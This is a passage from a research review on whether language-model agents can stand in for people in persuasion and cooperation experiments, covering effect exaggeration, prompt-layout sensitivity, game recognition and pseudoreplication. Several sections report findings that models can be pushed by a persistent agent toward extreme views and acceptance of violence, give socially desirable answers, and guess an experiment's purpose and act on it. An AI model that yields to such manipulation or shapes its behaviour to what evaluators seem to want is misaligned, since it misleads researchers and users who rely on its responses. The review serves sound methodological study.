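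Simulated people also make some measurements easier. Seckin and colleagues questioned their targets every five turns, then removed the questions and answers from the conversation so that they could not affect what the target said next. A human participant would remember the questions, which could affect their later replies.

The third reason is ethical. Seckin and colleagues wanted to know whether a persuader could make its target more extreme and more accepting of violence, and they say that testing this on people would raise serious ethical problems. Kowal and colleagues used simulated listeners for similar reasons when they tested whether models would argue for joining a terrorist group.

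### Influence on agents and influence on people

A study with simulated targets can show how agents influence other agents. Readers who also take it to show how agents influence people are assuming that people would have reacted the same way.

Seckin and colleagues' experiment shows how much this assumption matters. Both the persuader and the target were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The persuader first found out a belief the target considered important, such as that retirement improves quality of life. The target also picked a belief it considered unimportant from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches". The persuader then spent 30 turns trying to make one of the two beliefs more extreme. In the control conditions, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

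Compared with the control conditions, targets rated the belief as more important, felt more warmly toward its supporters relative to its opponents, and offered more money and time for it. They also became more accepting of violent protest and more willing to go to war for it. The effects were larger for beliefs the target already considered important, but also appeared for unimportant ones.

This finding is more plausible for agents than for people. It would be hard to believe that a chat made many people readier to go to war over mountains and beaches. For agents the finding is quite worrying, since it suggests that a persistent partner can raise an agent's stated commitment to almost anything. An assistant that has its owner's profile and access to their money is built much like the targets in this experiment, so the role-playing model is here an example of the system at risk rather than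 a stand-in for a person. Seckin and colleagues say explicitly that their study is about the vulnerability of AI agents and that agents are not models of humans.

Even the conclusion about agents has limits. The targets answered questions about spending money without spending any. They might also have gone along with the persuader by rating everything higher. To test this, Seckin and colleagues asked about two other beliefs, one related and one unimportant, after the persuader had addressed an important one. Ratings rose for the related belief but stayed low for the unimportant one, which is evidence against a general rise. However, the related beliefs were often close to paraphrases of the important ones. One target believed that spending time outdoors improves well-being, and its related belief was that fresh air and hard work promote clarity. A model that agreed with whatever the persuader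 said about one would probably agree about the other.

The experiments in which agents persuaded other agents to cooperate are direct evidence about groups of agents, but they cannot show how much a moral argument would change what people give.

### The same appeals to people and models

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) offers the most direct comparison. It tested attempts to encourage environmentally friendly behavior in three groups of about 1,200 each: American adults, models given the profiles of those same adults, and models given invented profiles. After the exclusion of people who failed an attention check, rushed or left answers incomplete, the analysis covered 1,129 people, 1,129 models with their profiles and 1,200 models with invented profiles.

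Every participant read a fixed text, talked to a chatbot for five rounds, or talked to a personalized chatbot that spent the first two rounds asking about the participant's life. The researchers also assigned one of four strategies:

- Moral foundations: appeal to right and wrong, shared responsibility and social norms.
- Future self: ask participants to imagine their own future.
- Action: give clear, practical suggestions.
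- Freestyle: let the language model choose its own approach.

The table shows the average change in participants' answers, apparently all after the chat without personalization. Each scale runs from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | People | Models with those people's profiles | Models with invented profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +0.014 | +0.050 | +0.101 |
| Intention to act | +0.007 | +0.107 | +0.187 |
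| Sustainable consumption | +0.017 | +0.139 | +0.246 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.001 | −0.209 | −0.166 |

On a 100-point scale, support for climate policies rose by about 1 point among people, 5 points among models given real people's profiles, and 10 points among invented participants. Using real profiles made the simulation more accurate, but it still greatly exaggerated the effect.

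The last row is odd because a short conversation cannot change how much plastic someone has already used. People's answers stayed the same, but both kinds of simulated participant apparently reported using much less. Doudkin and colleagues suggest that the models were producing socially desirable answers. If so, part of the increase in the other rows may also come from the models producing the answers a person ought to give after such a conversation.

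These results give little support for correcting the exaggeration by dividing simulated effects by a fixed number. Profile-based models overstated the human change by a factor of 3.5 for policy support, about 8 for sustainable consumption and about 16 for intentions. The last figure is very uncertain because the human change was so close to zero, but the factors differ enough that a correction based on one outcome could be badly wrong for another.

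The human changes are also uncertain. Doudkin and colleagues report adjusted averages for policy support that rise from 0.701 to 0.727, an increase of 0.026 rather than 0.014. The difference presumably comes from their statistical model, which they fitted to all three groups at once. Even with the larger figure, the simulated participants changed about four times as much as the human ones.

### The moral strategy and the model's own choice

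The moral strategy did slightly better than freestyle on policy support, apparently by 0.66 points on the 100-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.142). This comparison also pools the three groups, so about two thirds of its participants are models. When Doudkin and colleagues analyzed people separately, moral appeals again had no significant effect on any outcome.

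This does not show that moral appeals are useless, because a model free to choose its approach may well choose a moral argument, and the comparison could then be between two partly moral conversations. Every group also heard some kind of appeal, since even the fixed texts used the four strategies. The experiment can therefore show whether one strategy worked better than another, but not how much any of them achieved compared with no appeal.

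Only two results among people were statistically significant. Talking about one's future self in the personalized chat slightly increased intentions to act, and the chat without personalization slightly increased sustainable consumption. With nine outcomes and at least five comparisons for each, chance alone would produce about two such results.

Most outcomes were also self-reports of what participants believed, intended or usually did, and nobody checked what they later bought or threw away. The measures closest to behavior were a choice among twelve products and whether participants shared the material they had seen. Even these are only more answers when the participant is simulated, because a simulated person doesn't use products or have friends to share material with.

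### Negative correlations from four strategies

Simulated people could exaggerate every effect and still be useful if they ranked the strategies correctly. Doudkin and colleagues tested this by correlating the average results of simulated and real participants across the four strategies. For policy support and belief in climate change, measured after the conversations, the correlations were −0.912 (p = 0.088) and −0.891 (p = 0.109). For the change in reported plastic use, the correlation was −0.966 (p = 0.034). Taken literally, these negative correlations mean that strategies that worked better on simulated participants tended to work worse on real people.

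But each correlation has only four data points, one per strategy. With four points and no true relationship, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, at least if the averages follow the usual bell curve. The p-value is then simply

p = 1 − | r |

so a correlation stronger than 0.9 in one direction or the other comes up one time in ten by chance. Doudkin and colleagues calculated correlations before the conversation, after it and for the change, for most of their nine outcomes, which makes more than 20 in total. If 20 of these were independent, there would be a 50% chance of at least one as strong as −0.966 even if all the true correlations were zero.

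That strongest correlation also concerns reported plastic use, which hardly changed among people, so ranking the four strategies by their effect on people makes little sense. The problem is milder for policy support. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average for one strategy, with about 280 people, would have a standard error of 0.006. That is nearly half the total change of 0.014, and the differences between strategies were presumably smaller than that total.

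The averages in the table are good evidence of exaggeration. Doudkin and colleagues mention the −0.966 as evidence that invented participants overestimate effects, but a correlation does not measure the size of effects. It would be a perfect 1 even if the invented participants always changed exactly ten times as much as people. The correlations leave open whether simulated people rank strategies correctly.

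The ranking matters because Doudkin and colleagues had relied on it. Before the main experiment, they compared seven strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and kept the four that seemed most persuasive. None of the four worked well on people. They dropped scientific information, but in the much larger British study of political opinion described earlier, giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. The simulation may therefore have led them to drop the best candidate.

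### Targets that give in to repetition

One reason for the exaggeration may be that simulated people change their opinions with almost no argument. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* compared GPT-5, a capable persuader, with a "naive" persuader that only repeated a sentence such as "This proposition is true", followed by the proposition. An ordinary simulated target, a language model that knew its starting opinion but had no other help, moved 0.076 further with the naive persuader than with GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

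In one case, the target initially gave a rating of 0.03 to the claim that governments should have the right to censor the Internet. After GPT-5 argued against the target's view for four turns, the rating was still 0.03. When the naive persuader only repeated its sentence, the rating rose to 0.92, which looks much more like obedience than a change of mind. The researchers did not test the naive persuader on people, but few people seem likely to react this way.

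The researchers also built a target that does not decide for itself how far to move. Its beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with a probability attached to each. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention span might support the belief that social media make people stupid. After each message from the persuader, the target goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and notes which beliefs each claim supports or undermines, and whether it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
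2. A program raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs according to fixed rules. Some targets respond more to logic, others to emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

This Bayesian target moved 0.069 less with the naive persuader than with GPT-5. It also seemed more human than the ordinary simulated target. GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations of each kind, including the changes in belief, and scored from 0 to 100 how human the target appeared. Real people averaged 80.0, the Bayesian target 81.3 and the ordinary simulated target 64.7. Another ordinary target was given the network but no fixed rules for changing its beliefs. It scored 64.2, so the improvement probably came from the rules rather than the extra information.

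A language model's impression of what seems human is weak evidence, though, and a more direct test found no clear difference between the simulators. The researchers compared each simulator's final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs about the same proposition. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian simulator and 0.145 for both ordinary ones. Using another real person as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. The simulators' lower error doesn't show that they are more humanlike than a real person. Two individuals usually differ more from each other than either does from the average, so a simulator can do well on this test by giving middling answers.

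The choice of simulated target also changed which persuader ranked highest. Among six persuaders, the naive one ranked first with one ordinary target, second with the other and last with the Bayesian target. A company that trained a persuader on an ordinary simulated target could therefore reward it for bare assertion.

Ordinary targets were also easier to move toward some conclusions than others. GPT-5 moved one of them by 0.92 toward support for letting felons vote when it began strongly opposed, but could not move it at all when it began strongly in favor. This could help explain Doudkin and colleagues' results, since a model that already leans toward environmental protection might be easy to move back to that view. If so, simulated people would exaggerate the effect of appeals to cooperate but might understate the effect of appeals to be selfish. None of these studies tested that directly.

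### Too little variety

Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) also found exaggerated changes in belief in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, a study of political influence campaigns. Beliefs changed more in their 1,080 structured conversations between agents with different personalities than in human comparison data. They suggest that training models to be engaging makes them less psychologically realistic.

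Their agents also reproduced the broad differences between political parties, but the agents' views varied too little within each party and were too often stereotyped. This could be as serious a problem for studying cooperation as the exaggeration, because simulated groups with the right average but too few free-riders might keep cooperating long after human groups had stopped.

### Real changes of mind

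Simulated people can be too stubborn as well as too compliant. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks that reply with a symbol. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. The researchers then told eight language models to play the poster and say whether each reply changed their view.

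The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, since half of the replies had succeeded. GPT-5.5, the best of them, is much more recent than the models in most simulation studies. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so averaging several of them would probably not fix their errors.

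The models made different kinds of mistakes. The error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite conceded to about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 to only about 33%, so persuasion would look much easier in a study that used Gemini as the target than in one that used GLM. Results also varied within a single model, depending on how the task was framed. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it predicted that only about 20% of the replies would succeed. All eight models conceded less as observers, perhaps because they tend to agree less with someone who is not addressing them.

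Replies that appealed to emotion without giving any argument also persuaded the models less often than they persuaded people (24% of the time on average, compared with 42%). Only about 60 replies, or 1%, were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chen and colleagues did not label moral arguments separately, but they found that agreement between the models and people was about the same for posts about values as for posts about facts or policies. This suggests that the problem is not specific to moral questions.

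The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. They had no information about the posters beyond the post itself, and a detailed profile might have helped. Some replies may have failed only because the poster never read them. The posters had asked for counterarguments, so they were probably more open-minded than most people. Still, these were real changes of mind about opinions people actually held, which most experiments cannot measure.

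### A rational target that people did not resemble

Researchers can avoid an overly agreeable target by using a program that responds only to relevant facts. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, such a program made persuasion look much harder than it is.

The target had to choose among three policy proposals, and the persuader tried to get it to pick a particular one. Each proposal affected three things, such as the safety of language models or the speed of their development, and the target did not know all of these effects. Learning two particular facts would lead it to the persuader's choice, but learning everything would lead it to a different proposal. In the harder version of the game, the persuader also had to find out what the target knew and valued.

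In the first experiment the target was a "rational bot", which always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values and ignored everything except facts. In the second, people played the same role and earned a bonus for choosing well. In the third, people acted on their own values. These are the success rates in the harder version of the game:

| Target | OpenAI's o3 as persuader | Human persuaders |
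|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% |

o3 did no better than chance at persuading the bot, and human persuaders did clearly better. When the targets were people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, although the differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant.

The persuaders may have behaved differently with people than with the bot, so the researchers also calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts the people heard. In o3's conversations with people who had assigned values, the bot would have chosen the option the persuader favored 2% of the time, while the people chose it 51% of the time.

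People differed from the bot in more than gullibility. Across both kinds of persuader, they made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, a different choice that looked equally good on the facts they had in 20%, and a choice that was actually better for them in 19%. The bot never made the better choice. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original one, while people were often willing to take the one the persuader wanted. People may also have volunteered information the persuader needed, which the bot never did.

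Helping someone when you seem to lose nothing by it is a reasonable, cooperative habit, but a simulated target that acts only on its own payoff does not reproduce it. Such a rational bot would be an especially poor stand-in for people in an experiment on moral appeals, because it is designed not to respond to them.

The human figures come from small samples (43 games for the 51% and 23 for the 43%), but a gap between 2% and 51% is too large for sampling error to explain. The second and third experiments also excluded games with unexpected first choices, which removed about half of the completed games in the second and 61% in the third, so the people who remained may have been unusually careful.

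### When simulation works well

The best evidence in favor of simulation comes from games without persuasion. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played two-player games for lottery tickets. Both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate, and they played each game only once. Each player always earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. The 121 games differed in what a player earned by defecting against a cooperator or by cooperating with a defector. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, while in others cooperating was the best choice even for a selfish player.

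Three small open models played each game 20 times, without profiles. The table compares their cooperation rates with those of the festival visitors. It also includes the Nash equilibrium, which is what perfectly rational players would do if they cared only about their own points. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference from the visitors' rates across the 121 games.

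| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical error per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

Llama predicted human behavior clearly better than the standard theory of rational choice, even though it had no information about the individual players. This suggests that predicting how a whole population behaves does not always require detailed profiles.

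However, when the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. They got the human pattern only after guiding the model through the problem step by step and using a second model to discard answers with mistakes or contradictions. They also kept rewriting the instructions until the answers seemed plausible. The other two models matched human choices less closely, and a researcher without human data could not have known which of the three to trust.

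A better test would be to predict results that nobody has seen yet. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play 320 games that the festival visitors had not played. They published a detailed plan for testing the predictions on people but had not yet run that experiment.

Even if the predictions prove accurate, they are about how much people cooperate when nobody tries to influence them. With a typical error of 18 points, the predictions can distinguish games in which most people cooperate from games in which few do, but persuasion effects can be much smaller than that error. The cooperative assistant in Møller and colleagues' experiment raised people's contributions by only about 3% of what they could have given. The error would cancel out in a comparison of predictions with and without an appeal if it were the same in both, but that requires the model to respond to the appeal as people do.

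There is reason to doubt that it would. The Llama model that came closest to human cooperation is also the one Seckin and colleagues used for their targets, which became more willing to go to war over trivial beliefs. Giving both Llama and people some of the 121 games with a moral message added would show whether a model that predicts people's ordinary choices can also predict how an appeal changes those choices.

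## Other explanations for a measured effect

Cooperation may rise after a moral appeal for reasons other than the appeal's moral content, even if the experiment has a proper control group and the researchers have counted correctly. With language-model agents, a different prompt layout can change cooperation more than most appeals do, and the model's training texts probably included descriptions of the game. The result may also hold for only one model, even if the researchers ran that model many times.

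### The layout of the prompt

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of identical agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's prompt described its persona as a strategic player who wants to maximize its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bullet list or a table. In separate tests, they kept the paragraph and changed either the wording of the game or how they showed agents the earlier rounds.

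The same team's later paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives the resulting changes in cooperation in percentage points, with 30 runs per version. Changes in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph → list | −75.2 | −35.7 | −77.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph → table | (−1.2) | −36.0 | −14.3 | −7.7 |
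| Game: standard → moral wording | +19.3 | (−9.0) | (+0.8) | +2.2 |
| Game: standard → risk wording | (+4.7) | (−7.5) | +3.3 | −6.7 |
| Earlier rounds: largest gap between formats | 6.2 | (13.8) | (2.7) | (1.0) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the paragraph and 23% with the list. That 75-point difference is about four times the effect of moral wording on the same model and much larger than most of the persuasion effects described earlier. For example, cooperation stories beat nonsense stories by 17 points, one trained seed raised its teammates' contributions by about 7, and the cooperative assistant raised people's contributions by about 3.

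Layout may not be the only cause, because the three personas also differed slightly in wording. The list and the table both include the line "Stay strategic and competitive", while the paragraph only mentions staying competitive. This difference could explain the results for Gemini, which behaved almost identically with the list and the table, but it cannot explain those for GPT-5.2, which cooperated nearly as much with the table as with the paragraph.

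The baseline is also puzzling. Moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19 points, so the rate with the standard wording in that test was at most 81%. Yet GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds elsewhere with the same paragraph persona. Either the prompts differed in some other way or the same setup produced rates at least 17 points apart.

A prompt layout that stays the same in both conditions cannot by itself create a false persuasion effect. But it can hide a real one, since persuasion can barely increase cooperation if the rate is already 98% without it. Treatments often change the layout too, for example by adding a long story to only one of the prompts.

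The effect of layout can also depend on the opponent, so testing it in one setting is not enough. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple computer programs, replacing the paragraph with the table changed its cooperation by an average of 59 points. When it played against a copy of itself, the change was about 1 point.

Ye and colleagues want researchers to state their claim, list the design choices it could depend on and decide in advance how stable the result has to be. They would then vary those choices and limit the claim to the versions of the design in which it held. Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything and ask for less testing when a simulation only suggests a hypothesis than when it informs policy. For moral appeals, a useful minimum would be about ten wordings of the appeal and ten of the control text, each in several layouts.

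Researchers should also report how often they could not read an agent's answer in each version. In these experiments, an answer that was still unreadable after one retry counted as defection, so a layout that led to garbled answers would lower the measured rate of cooperation.

### Recognizing the game

An agent that recognizes the prisoner's dilemma from its training texts could reproduce the game's usual results or follow textbook advice. It could also infer what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, as human participants sometimes do.

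The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave six recent models the instructions from 576 simulation studies and asked them to identify each study's purpose. The models were right in 65% of cases overall and 91% of cases for studies of public goods and shared resources. An earlier check of 39 papers with older models averaged 51%, and the researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the two checks covered different sets of studies.

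A model that can name an experiment's purpose when asked may still not be influenced by it while playing. The paper's best evidence that recognition matters comes from a simulation of friendships and rivalries. According to a well-known theory, groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as two friends who share an enemy. The agents formed these patterns in 61% of cases when the prompt listed everyone's relationships, but in only 34% when they had to work out the relationships from conversation. The second version also gave the agents more varied personalities, so recognition may explain only part of the drop.

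Moral appeals make it harder to hide which answer the researchers want. An agent that reads a message about fairness just before a choice can easily infer that answer, even if the researchers have disguised the game. The control message therefore has to recommend the same choice without giving the moral reason.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested recognition directly by disguising the prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds and answered without reasoning first. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it and gives the first player's cooperation rate.

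| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement of the selfish solution | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name or game-theory language | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every payoff doubled, plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were named Cooperate and Defect. With neutral names, they cooperated about half the time or less. In six randomly generated social dilemmas, also with neutral names, they cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds. Their near-total cooperation in the standard game evidently depended on the action names.

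Llama 3 8B, by contrast, almost always defected when the game was named but cooperated about half the time when it wasn't, though that rate varied widely between runs. The moral version of *The Butterfly Effect* omits the name, which could by itself raise cooperation in a model like this.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also read off, after each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, which action the model would favor if processing stopped there. It favored defection for the first 24 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end before falling back to 39%. This late rise appeared when the actions were named Cooperate and Defect, whether or not the prompt named the game, but not when they were named Circle and Square. This looks more like a learned response to particular words than recognition of a whole experiment. Moral vocabulary could plausibly work in a similar way.

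These open models from 2024 behaved differently when they reasoned first. With reasoning, Llama 3 70B went from cooperating in every round to almost never cooperating, even in the named game.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and do not just recall what they have read. In its tournaments, models faced unfamiliar opponents, played in distinct styles and wrote explanations that took account of the opponent's past moves. This is decent evidence that they adapt. But a model can both recognize the game and reason about it, and its written explanation may not describe what produced the choice.

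An experiment on moral appeals could include a harmony game as a check. In this game, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If an appeal raises cooperation here, it has not overcome selfishness, because selfish players should already be cooperating. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models that do not reason before answering cooperated only about 60% of the time in a harmony game, although their play in the prisoner's dilemma had looked sophisticated.

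*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) suggests inventing a game that the model cannot have seen. Researchers could also present the same game under its real name, under a false name and without a name, to see whether behavior depends on the name or the payoffs. To check for hypothesis guessing, they could ask a fresh copy of the model what each prompt is meant to test, then see whether effects are larger for the prompts it guesses correctly.

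### Effects across models

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 82 models from 11 families, such as Claude, Llama and Qwen. Each model answered two versions of a voting question 20 times. In both versions, voters who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if fewer than half of all voters choose B. The individual version states that choosing A means survival. The group version says that everyone survives if most people choose B, and the reader has to infer that A is always safe. The share of B answers was 4.3% in the individual version and 68.8% in the group version.

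The share of B answers rose in all 11 model families, but by very different amounts: 10 points for DeepSeek (not statistically significant), 38 for Gemini, 62 for GPT and 100 for Mistral.

Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, which is doubtful. If everyone chooses A, everyone survives, so choosing A is not free-riding. Neither version makes a moral appeal, and the group version may work mainly by making the safe option less obvious. Consistent with this explanation, only 25% of responses with visible reasoning chose B in the group version, compared with 81% of the others. That comparison was exploratory, though, and other differences between the models could explain the gap.

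A change of wording can therefore affect nearly every family, but moral wording may not. In the prisoner's dilemma, moral wording changed the four models' cooperation by +19.3, −9.0, +0.8 and +2.2 points, an average of 3.3. If the four were a random sample of models, the 95% confidence interval for that average would run from about −15 to +22, which is too wide to tell whether moral wording generally raises cooperation. The same calculation for Wang and Zhang's 11 families gives an average of 64 points and an interval from 47 to 81.

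Developers also replace their models so quickly that a result can become outdated before anyone repeats it. *CoopEval* (2026) cites research in which earlier models were unusually forgiving compared with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across developers and generations and reaches the conclusion in its title. Many of the agents described in earlier sections ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Those results still hold for those models but are weak evidence about newer ones.

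It would help if each new experiment included at least one older open model, so that researchers could tell whether a changed result came from the new model or the new method. A company can withdraw a closed model, but researchers can rerun an open one for as long as somebody keeps the files.

### Repeated runs of one model

Running one model 100 times is not like testing 100 people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that separate runs can be independent samples of what one model does with one prompt, but they all come from the same trained network. They don't show how results would differ with other models or prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for analyses that treat each response as an independent participant.

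In the extreme case, every run gives the same result. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B answered without reasoning and cooperated in 100% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, whether it had access to no earlier rounds or 80. The standard deviation was zero, so more runs would have added almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, gives the arithmetic for nearly identical answers. Running each of 225 short scenarios 30 times produces 6,750 answers from one model, and counting them all as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √30, or about 5.5.

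The statistical significance of Wang and Zhang's results for Mistral depends on whether answers or models are counted. The 60 answers to each version came from three models, at a setting that makes repeated answers very similar, and all three models switched completely. A test that counts every answer separately gives p < 0.001, while a simple test that counts each model once and checks whether all three moved in the same direction gives p = 0.25. The overall result still holds because it is based on many more models.

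Extra runs help only with one of the sources of uncertainty. Roughly,

variance of the average effect = V(models) / M + V(wordings) / W + V(runs) / (M × W × R)

where V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) from each source, M is the number of models, W the number of wordings and R the number of runs of each combination. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 points between models, about the spread among the four prisoner's dilemma results, 8 between wordings and 30 between runs. Four models, one wording and 30 runs of each give a standard error of 10.4 points. Ten times as many runs, 1,200 in all, lower it only to 10.0. Eight models, ten wordings and five runs of each combination lower it to 5.2 with 400 runs.

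Because runs cost little, researchers can also easily try many prompts and report only the one that worked. They can guard against this by publishing their prompts and analysis plan before collecting data.

### A design that separates the explanations

One experiment could test most of these explanations together. It would use the collective-risk game from the study by Møller and colleagues, because there is an honest case for contributing in that game on both moral and selfish grounds. The researchers would randomly assign whole groups of five to one of four conditions:

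- Moral message: giving your share is the fair way to treat the others.
- Self-interest message: giving your share can protect your own tokens.
- Neutral message: this is a reminder of the rules you read at the start.
- No message.

All three messages would be the same length, state the same facts about the threshold and the risk, and suggest the same contribution of 6 tokens. Unlike in Møller and colleagues' experiment, only the closing reason would differ.

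The game would last 15 rounds, with a message before each of rounds 6 to 10 and none before the others. Each player would then make one more decision with strangers, as in the transfer test described earlier.

Some groups would consist of real people and others of agents. For the agents, the researchers would delete the messages from the record after round 10. They would use at least eight models from different developers, ten wordings of each message and several layouts. They would run both a familiar version of the game and one with an invented setting and neutral names for the actions.

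| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Moral persuasion | The moral message raises contributions more than the other two, and part of its lead remains after round 10 and with strangers |
| Any good reason works | The moral and self-interest messages do equally well, and both beat the neutral one |
| Following a suggestion | All three messages do equally well, and their effect disappears when they stop |
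| Better understanding of the rules | All three messages do equally well, and their effect lasts |
| Prompt format | The ranking of the messages changes with the layout or wording |
| Recognition of the game | The moral message leads in the familiar version but not in the invented one |
| Guessing the purpose | The moral message leads most where a fresh copy of the model, or a separate group of people, can tell what the researchers hope to find |
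| Model dependence | The moral message leads with some models but not with others |
| False replication | The lead is significant if every run counts separately, but not if models and wordings are the units |

If the moral message outperformed the other messages only among agents, the experiment would give no reason to expect it to work on people. Several explanations could also be true at once. Suppose people contribute 50% of their tokens without a message, 58% with the neutral message, 61% with the self-interest message and 64% with the moral one. Of the 14-point increase, 8 points would come from the reminder and the suggestion, about 3 from having any reason, and the other 3 from the moral content.

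The human part would be expensive because it needs many participants. If group averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the researchers need about 63 groups per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two messages. That is 1,260 people in all, about as many as Møller and colleagues recruited. Detecting a 3-point difference, like the one in the example, would take about 175 groups per condition, or 3,500 people. Using each group's first five rounds as a baseline would reduce these numbers somewhat.
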